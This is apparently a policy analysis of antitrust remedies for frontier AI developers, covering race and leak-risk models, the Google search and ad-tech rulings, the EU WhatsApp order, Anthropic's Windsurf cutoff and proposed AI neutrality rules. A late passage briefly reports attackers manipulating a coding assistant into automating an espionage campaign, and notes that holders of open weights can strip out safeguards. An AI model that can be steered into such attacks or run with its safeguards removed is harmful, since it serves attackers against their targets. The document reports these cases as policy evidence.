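In the 2013 model each team chooses its precautions once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If they see each other's decisions immediately, at least one of them always goes as far as a monopolist would, and usually further, but both eventually stop if the danger grows large enough relative to the profit. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both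 may continue until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops loses ground while its rival carries on unaware.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger arises only when capability gets ahead of it. In one of their examples, safety advances at half the top speed of capability, and a firm gains twice as much profit from its own progress as it loses from the same amount of progress by its rival. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a slow pace together. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, restraint can last, and always racing at top speed is no longer an equilibrium. Two selfish firms can therefore restrain each other without a regulator, as long as a disaster would ruin them both.

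These results conflict with the 2013 model in ways that matter for remedies. Armstrong and colleagues find that public information usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding unreleased models makes restraint harder to sustain. The two findings concern different kinds of information. A firm has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close, but also a reason to slow down if it can see the rival doing so. A disclosure order could reveal both how close a rival is and whether it is slowing down.

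The models also differ on how a lead affects safety. In the 2013 model, a leader uses its lead to work on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that holds back lets the follower catch up, and a larger lead can make the leader less willing to hold back. Which model fits better depends on whether a leading developer would use spare time for testing. Neither is very reassuring about rivals that a national order can't reach. A model of the race between countries by RAND, a US research organisation, suggests that their incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

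### How the risk of a leak grows with the number of holders

A remedy could also increase the number of companies that hold a dangerous model's weights, and a thief needs to get into only one of them. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of a serious leak, and that the leaks are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 14% for three holders and 34% for eight. The 5% is illustrative, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

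The other assumptions matter almost as much:

| Assumption | Three holders | Eight holders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% risks | 14% | 34% |
| Shared safeguards cut each holder's risk to 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Same 5% risk each, including a 3% risk of a fault that exposes everyone | 9% | 18% |
| Original three at 5%, five new holders at 10% | 14% | 49% |

Only very good safeguards can offset a larger number of holders. Eight holders would each need to cut their yearly risk of a leak to 1.9% to match the combined risk of three holders at 5% each. New entrants may find this hard because they have smaller security teams and less experience. If they are twice as likely to leak as the established firms, the yearly chance that at least one of the eight leaks is close to one half.

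Correlated failures lower the calculated total, because leaks that happen together count only once. Counting them once is right if the eight companies hold copies of the same model, since one stolen copy is enough to do the damage. But if they hold different models, a fault that exposes all of them at once is worse than a single leak. Shared security software could also add a risk to the existing 5% instead of replacing part of it.

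The risk of a leak also depends on how long the capability stays exclusive. If anyone can download an equally capable model after six months, secrecy matters only until then, and the chance of a leak in that period is 7% with three holders and 19% with eight. If the capability stayed exclusive for five years, the chances would be 54% and 87%. Customers who use the model through an API don't count as holders, so adding them doesn't change these figures unless they can extract the capability by distillation.

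### Why more competitors might improve safety

When more companies hold a technology, a leak becomes more likely because only one of them has to fail, but a total outage becomes less likely because all of them have to fail at once. If three providers are each down 1% of the time, independently, a customer who can switch between them instantly has no service only one-millionth of the time. A monopolist that is down 1% of the time leaves all its customers without service for that time. Similarly, when AT&T's network collapsed in 1990, some callers got through on competitors' networks.

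In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal and running it costs little, so one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Three years later, three companies still share the frontier, so it isn't a monopoly yet. Vipra and Korinek accept that a dominant firm may take more account of accidents and misuse, since it doesn't have to hurry. But its customers can't punish it by leaving, it may gain too much influence over its regulator, and a flaw in its model could affect the whole economy. They recommend keeping the market open to entrants and regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with safety standards and equal access rights.

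A monopolist may also release an unsafe product because other people bear most of the harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows how this depends on liability. Suppose a safe product earns the firm 1 and gives customers a further benefit of 4, while an unsafe one causes harm of 100. In the simplest version of the paper's model, releasing the product benefits society only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 5%. A monopolist that has to pay for only 5 of the 100 would release it at any chance below about 17%. If the firm were liable for 20, it would release the product exactly when doing so benefits society. Liability for the full 100 would make it too cautious, because the firm doesn't receive the benefit to customers.

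When Choi and colleagues add a second firm to their model, competition can worsen the timing of release. Both firms may release too early if the first to release keeps most of the customers, or wait too long if each can learn from the other's mistakes. Early release is more likely when the two products tend to have the same flaws. A firm then expects that if its own product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so reaching customers first is more valuable. This counts against remedies that spread one company's design through the industry, and in favour of those that encourage different designs or make switching easier.

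The risk to its reputation can also deter a seller from being careless. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams that skip precautions work faster and so win more of the market, but they may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose the market is worth 10, precautions cost 1, and a careless team works twice as fast. Against a careful rival, a careful team gets half the market and earns 4 after costs, while a careless team gets two-thirds and earns 6.7 if it isn't found out. Carelessness is less profitable on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. A monopolist would face much weaker pressure to be careful because its customers would have no rival to switch to.

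This requires customers to know and care about the risk. The Civitas Institute, a pro-competition think tank in Texas, lists consumer knowledge as a condition for a competitive market to produce well-behaved AI, and thinks research and new disclosure laws are improving that knowledge. It seems plausible that informed customers would avoid a model that deletes their files, but less plausible that they would avoid one that helps them attack somebody else.

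A major difference between the models is who bears the loss. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster falls on the team that skipped precautions, much as it would under full liability, so each team has a strong reason to be careful however many rivals it has. In Gan's model, a disaster ruins everyone, so part of the loss a team causes falls on the others.

### When weak rules for customers backfire

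An access duty would let more companies build products on a developer's AI model, and a regulator might respond by setting safety rules for those companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how such rules can reduce safety. In their formal model, a developer first invests in the AI model's safety, then a specialist firm adapts it and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

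In a small example using their formulas, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.75, and the product's final safety is 1.0. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, which it already exceeds. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.8 alone. This raises the developer's profit to 0.8 and cuts the specialist's to 0.16. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.8.

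Rules that bind both firms can prevent this. If the developer must add at least 0.6 and the final product must reach 1.2, both firms earn 0.84, so both safety and profits rise. Each firm would have liked the other to invest more, and the rules require it to.

The same formulas imply that structural separation can reduce safety. A single company that did both jobs and kept all the revenue would choose a safety level of 2.0, twice what the separate firms choose, because it would receive the full return on each improvement. This assumes that customers pay more for a safer product; if they don't, integration gives the company no such reason to invest.

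### What would have to be measured

The models disagree mainly because they assume different facts about the industry, some of which researchers could measure. The most important for the race models is the leader's advantage in months, along with an estimate of how much a particular order would shorten it. Researchers would also need to check whether leaders use that advantage for safety, as the 2013 model assumes. Developers' records of when they finished testing, and what they did when a rival was close behind, could show this. The same records might show how much precautions delay a release. If thorough testing adds only a few days, a developer gains little by skipping it.

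The value of arriving first is easier to observe. If customers move to a better model within weeks, arriving first is worth little and additional competitors are less dangerous. If the first developer keeps its customers for years, both Gan's model and that of Choi and colleagues predict stronger pressure to hurry. Sales records from before and after major releases would help to distinguish these cases. They could also show whether developers lose business after a safety failure becomes public, as the argument from reputation assumes. Court judgments and insurance contracts would roughly indicate how much of the harm a developer would have to pay for.

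For leaks, a regulator would need the yearly rate at established firms and at new ones, and a list of the software and suppliers they share. The leak rate is probably the hardest figure to get, because a company may never discover that someone has copied its weights.

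## Which remedies the law could impose on frontier AI developers

Formal models assume that someone can order a breakup or a licence. A US court can order either only after a plaintiff proves that a firm illegally monopolized a market, and every part of that claim would be hard to prove against an AI developer. European authorities have more freedom, and legislatures could impose these remedies without such proof.

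### Defining a market and proving dominance

A plaintiff has to name the market that the developer dominates. Courts usually ask which products customers would switch to after a small price rise, and treat those products as one market. This test is hard to apply to AI models, because one model can write code, answer questions and make pictures, and because quality keeps changing along with price.

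A developer's share depends heavily on the choice of market. The judge in the Google search case, Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, cited estimates of chatbot use from OpenAI and Google. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, use Menlo Ventures' estimate of what businesses spend on API access:

| Measure | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot market (OpenAI's estimate) | December 2024 | 85% | 3% | 7% |
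| Daily queries to six chatbots (Google's estimate) | March 2025 | 71% | not listed | 8% |
| API spending (Menlo Ventures' estimate) | Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |

The estimates are up to a year apart, which explains some of the differences but probably not most. A court could have found OpenAI dominant if it looked at chatbots in early 2025, but would have doubted that any company was dominant if it looked at API sales later that year.

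The plaintiff also has to show that the developer's power lasts. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI had half of API spending at the end of 2023 and lost nearly half of that share in two years. The FTC faced a similar problem when it tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the FTC because Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube, whatever its earlier position. The FTC has appealed. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the appeals court not to revive the case.

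Ramzanali and Rajan warn that frequent changes of leader could amount to a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader enjoys the benefits of a monopoly for the few months after a major release. They also think short leads could compound into lasting control. They may be right, but litigation is far too slow to deal with a monopoly that lasts six months. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and did not get a final judgment until December 2025.

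### Proving unlawful conduct

The plaintiff must then show that the developer kept rivals out by improper means. Ramzanali and Rajan describe some practices that could support a case. Under Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure cloud was the sole provider of computing for OpenAI's models for several years. An FTC investigation found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a partner AI developer. A developer might also sell its model only bundled with other products, or forbid customers to use rival models.

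The two real examples concern cloud companies, so they would support a case against Microsoft or one of its cloud competitors better than a case against Anthropic or OpenAI.

A plaintiff can rely on several practices together. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the online advertising business. She considered the combined effect of Google's whole strategy, according to *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. This approach could help a plaintiff whose evidence consists of many small restrictions on customers.

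### The right to refuse to deal

A competitor that wants access to a developer's model faces a further obstacle, because US law strongly protects a company's right to choose its customers. In *Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised this right "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". Justice Antonin Scalia left out that condition when he quoted the rule in *Trinko* (2004). In *The Antitrust Law of Refusal to Deal* (2026), published in his newsletter The Monopoly Problem, Hovenkamp calls the quotation misleading, and he thinks Scalia's opinion came close to eliminating the duty to deal.

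In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court refused to add antitrust liability to a dominant telephone company's existing statutory duty to connect its competitors. If antitrust law doesn't oblige a telephone monopoly to share its network, it is unlikely to oblige an AI developer to share its weights. Congress could still impose such a duty by statute, as it did for telephone companies.

The main exception comes from *Aspen* (1985). Two ski companies had sold a joint lift ticket until the larger one ended the arrangement, expecting to win more business alone. The Court held that a dominant firm can be liable for ending a voluntary arrangement if doing so limits competition and has no good business reason. Hovenkamp thinks this rule encourages joint investment, because a smaller partner can trust the larger one not to pull out later. A general right to demand access would instead encourage companies to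 wait for others to build what they need.

In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the exception to Align Technology. Align makes devices for straightening teeth and the digital scanners that measure patients' mouths to fit them. Other companies' scanners could work with its devices too. Align wanted one of these companies to make its scanner compatible only with Align's devices. After the company refused, Align ended their relationship, and two dental practices sued.

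The Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiffs must first show that Align lacked a reasonable and genuine business justification. They cannot win merely by arguing that the harm to competition outweighed the justification. The court reversed a judgment in Align's favour because a jury should decide whether its stated reason was a pretext.

The decision's most useful distinction for AI developers is between "primary" and "secondary" refusals. In a primary refusal, a firm turns away a competitor that wants to copy the technology that makes the firm dominant. In a secondary refusal, the competitor only wants to connect its own product to that technology, and the court thought such cases resembled tying or exclusive dealing. Refusing to share a model's weights would be a primary refusal, and a challenge to it would almost certainly fail. A coding company that wants to keep using an API has a better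 claim, unless it is also using the API to train a competing model.

Under the decision, a developer that cuts off a customer for misuse has a good defence if misuse was the real reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so the Ninth Circuit could well decide the first such case.

### Google search: why the court refused a breakup

In August 2024 Judge Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers, under exclusive contracts, to make its search engine the default. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and perhaps later the Android operating system. He refused both requests in September 2025.

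Appeals courts have told judges to order divestitures only with great caution and to require clearer proof of causation than for other remedies. Mehta found that the contracts had helped to preserve the monopoly, but so had Google's engineering, investment and brand. After two trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts to justify a sale. The government also had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale.

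Mehta also expected the sale of Chrome to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome depends on Google for sign-in, data storage, cybersecurity, automatic updates and protection from dangerous websites, and a new owner might not be able to replace them. Mehta was mainly worried that the product would get worse, but a browser without reliable updates is also easier to attack. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a forced sale if the staff and systems that protect its models served the whole company.

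### How AI changed the search remedy

No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but at the remedies hearing in 2025 it was the main subject of the first witness's testimony. This change made Mehta more cautious about some remedies and led him to widen others.

The government wanted to ban almost all of Google's payments for default placement, which had exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Mehta accepted the reasoning behind a ban but feared that phone makers and small browser companies would suffer. He was also encouraged by the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI products that might challenge Google. So he allowed the payments for now and said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

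But he also worried that Google would use its dominance in search to gain an advantage in AI. The order therefore covers Google's AI products if answering questions on a wide range of topics is among their main functions. For example, Google cannot require a phone maker to install Gemini as a condition of getting Google Maps. Google objected that it had no market power in AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which explains the final judgment of December 2025, rejected the objection because a remedy can reach beyond the monopolized product to prevent similar conduct.

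The order defines "Google" to include DeepMind, the laboratory that helps develop Gemini. A frontier AI developer is therefore already subject to an antitrust order, although the order arose from its search business.

### What Google must share, and with whom

Mehta reasoned that the exclusive contracts had brought Google far more searches than its competitors, and that it had used the resulting data to improve its search engine. The order makes it share some of that data:

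| Material | Must Google provide it? |
|---|---|
| Search index data, such as web addresses, dates of Google's visits and spam scores | Yes, one snapshot for each competitor, at cost |
| Records of what users searched for and how they interacted with the results | Yes, two datasets, at least twice |
| Search results for a competitor's own users | Yes, as a paid service for five years |
| Contents of the web pages in the index | No |
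| Ranking models, ranking signals and trained AI models | No |
| Data used to train Gemini | No |
| Advertising data, and Google's database of facts about people, places and things | No |

Mehta left out Gemini's training data because there was little evidence that Google used search records to train Gemini models, or that those records gave Gemini an advantage over other chatbots. He did not rule that AI training data are exempt from such remedies, so a plaintiff with better evidence might get a different ruling.

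In the first year, a competitor may use the search results service for at most 40% of its queries, and the share then declines so that the competitor has to build its own search engine. Google may prohibit scraping, and it does not have to answer artificial queries that a competitor submits to improve its own technology. The government had wanted both restrictions removed, which would have allowed something close to distillation, with one search engine learning systematically from another's answers.

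Only a "Qualified Competitor" can get the data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete. AI companies can qualify, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia mentioned OpenAI as one that should have no difficulty renewing its status. The government decides who qualifies after consulting a committee of technical experts, like the one in the Microsoft decree.

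Google wanted every competitor to requalify each year. The government called this unnecessary red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. Mehta sided with Google, because the misuse has probably already happened by the time anyone has a reason to start an audit. A yearly check can stop further deliveries to a careless company but cannot retrieve the data the company already has.

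Google must also apply privacy techniques before it releases user data. Mehta expected the data to contain highly sensitive information even then, so competitors need a licence that forbids them to sell or share it without permission. They may use the data only for search engines, search advertising and AI products. Google also wanted to limit the data's use to serving people in the United States, but Mehta dropped this condition because many search engines run one system worldwide.

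The order lasts six years, and Judge Mehta expected setting it up to take the first year. It may take longer. In October 2026, Google complained to the court that the government's plans for carrying out the order went beyond what the judge had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it competed on the merits and broke no law. The government defends the verdict but wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

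### Google advertising: a second refusal

The advertising case looked more promising for a breakup because the illegal conduct involved the products the government wanted to separate. Google runs AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space, and DFP, the software publishers use to manage that space. Brinkema had found that Google illegally tied the two products together. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. She rejected all three on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.

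Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, sets out Judge Brinkema's reasons for rejecting a breakup and disagrees with most of them. Brinkema considered a breakup too complex and thought that data sharing and interoperability would achieve the same result. She agreed with Google that divestiture is not a remedy for unlawful tying. She also criticised the government for not securing a buyer. Montoya thinks this criticism was unreasonable, because potential buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business.

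Digiday reported that Brinkema raised another practical difficulty during the trial. Microsoft was an obvious buyer, but the purchase would need its own antitrust review. Appeals could also delay a sale for years while the market changed. Both difficulties would be worse for an AI developer, because most companies that could afford to buy half of one are large technology firms, and the models on sale would be obsolete before the appeals ended.

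AI was again a reason for restraint. Brinkema thought it might threaten the "stability and growth" of advertising on the open web, although she accepted that it had made less progress there than in search. Montoya replies that predictions of AI weakening Google's hold on search have so far proved wrong. She has a point, since Mehta himself found that Google's AI summaries had increased the number of searches. However, a judge would probably be even more reluctant to intervene in a case about AI models, because the fast-changing technology would itself be the product at issue.

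Brinkema instead ordered Google to let publishers reach its advertisers without using AdX. Google must also make DFP work with other exchanges as it does with AdX, and give those exchanges the same real-time data. The order lasts six years; the government had asked for 15. The Justice Department welcomed these measures but left open an appeal over the breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has an appeal too. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers seeking damages have asked another court not to delay their trial.

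Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up major technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder to split than Google's advertising business because they grew mostly from within, leaving a court few past mergers to undo.

### European law: duties without a monopoly verdict

The European Commission can act faster because it decides cases itself. It still has to find dominance under Article 102, but it can order interim measures on preliminary findings, before it has established an abuse.

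The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that the Commission designates mainly by turnover and number of users, without requiring a finding of dominance or abuse. Under the DMA, Google has to share search data with other search engines in Europe, a duty that took more than five years of litigation in the United States. The Act also has security exceptions. For example, a gatekeeper that must open its operating system to others may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity.

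The DMA could directly impose access duties on AI developers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that the Commission has so far decided against extending the Act to generative AI services. A developer that owns a gatekeeper platform, such as Google, still has duties because of that platform.

### The WhatsApp order

The Commission used Article 102 against Meta in 2026. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) traces the history of the case. In May 2022 Meta opened a WhatsApp interface that let businesses of all sizes exchange messages with customers. AI companies began to offer their assistants through it, with Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT joining in 2024. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately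 to new assistants and from January 2026 to those already there.

The Commission opened proceedings in December. In March 2026 Meta replaced the ban with a fee of about €0.05 to €0.13 per message, depending on the country. A developer whose assistant sent a user 20 messages a day would have owed roughly €29 to €79 a month for that user. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a refusal.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to readmit the assistants within five working days, on the terms that had applied before the ban, under which replies to users' questions were free. The order can last up to three years, and Meta risks a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it disobeys. Schrepel says that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero. The findings are provisional, and the main proceedings will decide whether Meta broke the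 law.

The legal reasoning could affect AI developers more than the price. Since the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant firm that built infrastructure for its own use has had to share it only under strict conditions, one of which is that competitors cannot do without it. In the *Android Auto* case of February 2025, the EU's top court dropped that condition for platforms developed for others to use. According to Schrepel, the WhatsApp order is the first Commission decision to apply the new rule. The Commission also rejected the argument that a duty to share would discourage investment, because Meta had already decided to invest and to give others access.

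A model API is also a platform that its owner built for others to use, so the Commission could apply the same reasoning if it found an AI developer dominant and that developer had cut off customers. The developer of a closed model has kept the weights for its own use, so a demand for them would probably still have to meet the *Bronner* conditions.

The reasoning could also lead a company that expects to lose the right to close an interface to never open it, or to open it only to a few chosen partners. If the Commission applied the five-day deadline to a dangerous model, the developer could restore old accounts in time but could not vet a large number of new customers.

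### Windsurf and the proposal for AI neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to impose a duty directly on AI developers. Their main example is Anthropic's decision to end Windsurf's direct access to some Claude models. By April 2025, the start-up had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. Press reports in early May said the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice of the change, and some frustrated users left for competitors.

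An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing lasting partnerships because its capacity was limited. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that included hiring Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and the coding company Cognition bought the rest.

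Windsurf would have had an arguable case if the *Align* decision had existed then, because Anthropic had dealt with Windsurf voluntarily and Windsurf wanted to connect to Claude rather than copy it. But Windsurf would have had to prove that Anthropic was dominant and show that Anthropic's stated reasons were unreasonable or a pretext. A jury might accept that a company doesn't want to supply its main competitor.

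The neutrality rule would avoid these difficulties by forbidding any unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Developers would have to treat their own applications, and those of companies they had invested in, like anyone else's. They could still offer different tiers of service. The draft statute would also forbid them to:

- bundle a model with products that customers do not need in order to use it
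- favour their affiliates when computing power is scarce
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several
- use an application's confidential business information to compete with it

Anyone who offers a foundation model would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. The rule would apply to providers of any size, so nobody would have to define a market or prove dominance.

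Ramzanali and Rajan consider other ways to get neutrality weaker. The FTC could write a rule using its existing powers, though companies would surely challenge it in court. A judge could order neutrality after an antitrust verdict, but only for one developer at a time. Developers could promise it voluntarily, but they have little reason to do so without political pressure. States might also act, as California did with net neutrality for internet providers.

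Under the proposal's security exceptions, developers would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that are on US sanctions and national security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates security risks, but their draft does not quite provide them. It says that nothing in the rule requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, that frees the developer from having to prevent misuse, when the aim was presumably to let it refuse service in order to prevent misuse. A court might still reach the intended result, since refusing a malicious customer is hardly unreasonable discrimination, but Congress would need to correct the wording.

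The draft also doesn't say who would check a developer's security claims. It doesn't say whether a developer could release a risky model to a few vetted customers first, which would depend on whether vetted and unvetted customers count as "similarly situated".

### Separating chips, cloud and models

Neutrality leaves a developer with a reason to favour its own businesses, and structural separation would remove that reason. *Computational Power and AI* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed separating cloud computing from chip design and from the development of AI models. Of the frontier developers, Google would be affected most, because it does all three. Amazon and Microsoft would also have to choose between businesses.

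A strict separation rule could affect Anthropic and OpenAI through their investors. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have put billions into Anthropic, and that Microsoft and Nvidia have also put billions into OpenAI. If these companies had to sell their stakes, the developers might have to pay more for computing or find new funding. A separation rule would need less of a security exception than an access duty, because it would not entitle any new customer to use a model.

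Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with non-discrimination and interoperability rules. They also support public options, meaning publicly run computing or models that compete with private ones. A public option requires no lawsuit and takes nothing from existing developers, but it needs a great deal of public money. A government that ran its own frontier model would also have to guard it.

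All these remedies except a court-ordered breakup would probably require new legislation. *Trinko* makes courts reluctant to design access rules themselves, and the judges in both Google cases limited their orders to what they thought the violation justified. Congress does not face those limits, but it has so far passed none of the major bills on digital platforms, including one that would have banned self-preferencing.

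### The case against intervention

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues against forced sharing in a 2026 paper for the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre at George Mason University. He contends that AI markets are contestable, meaning that the threat of new competition keeps the leading companies in check, and that forced sharing would weaken the incentive to invest.

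The first claim had good support in 2025. Mehta found that the AI industry was highly competitive, with many new entrants, plenty of capital and constant changes of leader. Anthropic also took API sales from OpenAI, which suggests that business customers do switch. But both companies were already near the front, so their rivalry is weaker evidence that a newcomer could join them. By late 2026 the most capable public models still came from the same three companies.

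Whether forced sharing discourages investment depends on what a company has to share. Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, told the court that up to ten years of data sharing would reduce Google's incentive to innovate, since competitors would collect part of the return. Judge Mehta protected Google's ranking technology for that reason, but he doubted that the effect would be large, because better competitors would also push Google to improve.

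Sharing can discourage the recipients from investing as well. Brave, a small company with its own search engine, warned Mehta that if Google had to sell its search results at cost, newcomers would simply resell them under another name. Brave also sells search results and could not have matched the price. Mehta accepted this argument and ordered Google to supply its results at market rates. An order for cheap access to a leading AI model could similarly hurt smaller developers that sell access to their own models.

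Barnett's objection is therefore strong against forced licensing of weights, which would let competitors sell what another developer paid to build. It is weaker against neutrality, because the developer could still set its own prices as long as it charged similar customers the same. Neutrality would still reduce what the developer could earn by favouring its own applications.

### Likely remedies

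The likelihoods in this table are rough judgements for the period to the end of 2031:

| Remedy | Most plausible legal route | Main obstacles | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a developer into competing companies | US monopolization verdict | Market definition, lasting dominance, causation and no obvious dividing line | Very unlikely |
| Forced licensing of weights | US monopolization verdict or EU Article 102 decision | *Trinko* in the United States, *Bronner* in the EU | Very unlikely |
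| Separating cloud or chips from models | New legislation | Opposition from some of the largest US companies | Unlikely |
| Sharing data with competitors | US verdict or the DMA | Proof that the data gave the firm an illegal advantage (US); no extension of the DMA to AI services | Already ordered for Google search, unlikely for AI training data |
| Neutrality rule for all model APIs | Federal or state legislation | No sign that Congress will act | Unlikely federally, possible in a state |
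| Restoring API access to a particular customer | EU interim measures, or a US claim under *Aspen* and *Align* | Proof of dominance, and any genuine business or safety reason | Possible, more so in the EU |
| Admitting competing AI assistants to a dominant platform | EU Article 102 or the DMA | Final decision in the WhatsApp case | Already ordered against Meta, further orders likely |
| Ban on exclusive or tied distribution of AI products | US verdict | Google's appeal; proof of dominance for other developers | Already ordered for Google, possible for others |

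## Whether each remedy would spread dangerous AI capability

An antitrust remedy spreads a dangerous capability only if it gives someone something they lacked and could use. An order could require an AI developer to share or transfer patents, written know-how, API access, user data, weights, staff or a whole business, and these would transfer very different amounts of capability.

Patent licensing was the main historical remedy, but it would probably do little to spread AI capability. A patent is already public, so a licence adds only permission, and lack of permission doesn't seem to hold AI developers back. Google owns a US patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and competitors have used it for years without any known lawsuit. Developers protect their lead mainly with trade secrets, such as how they choose training data and which experiments failed.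 Developers also need computing power, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

Written know-how would help competitors more, as Bell's transistor books did. An order to disclose training methods would save them from repeating expensive failures. But AI developers often work out each other's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Such ideas would presumably matter more to a company such as Meta or xAI, which already has the computing power.

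### Weights and API access

A developer that sells API access keeps control of the model, so it can record what customers ask, refuse dangerous requests, improve its safeguards and close accounts. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes a Chinese state-linked group that manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into automating most of an espionage campaign against 30 targets. Anthropic was able to detect and disrupt the campaign in 2025 because it was running the model the attackers used, but it did so only after the campaign had started.

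A developer can also withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company removed both models for everyone that day. Anthropic thought the order unjustified because the weakness that prompted it seemed minor and other public models could do the same things.

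Once a developer shares a model's weights, nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards, pass the model on and run it on private machines that the developer can't monitor. A court could order a licensee to delete its copy, but it can't do so for copies it doesn't know about.

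API access is not completely reversible either. Closing an account doesn't take back an attack program the customer has already written, or the answers a competitor has saved to train its own model.

### How far open-weight models trail

Capability also spreads without any antitrust remedy. The best measure of this baseline is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate index for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers can't see the questions. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking ability by how long the same tasks would take a human.

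| Source | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, for models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
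| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
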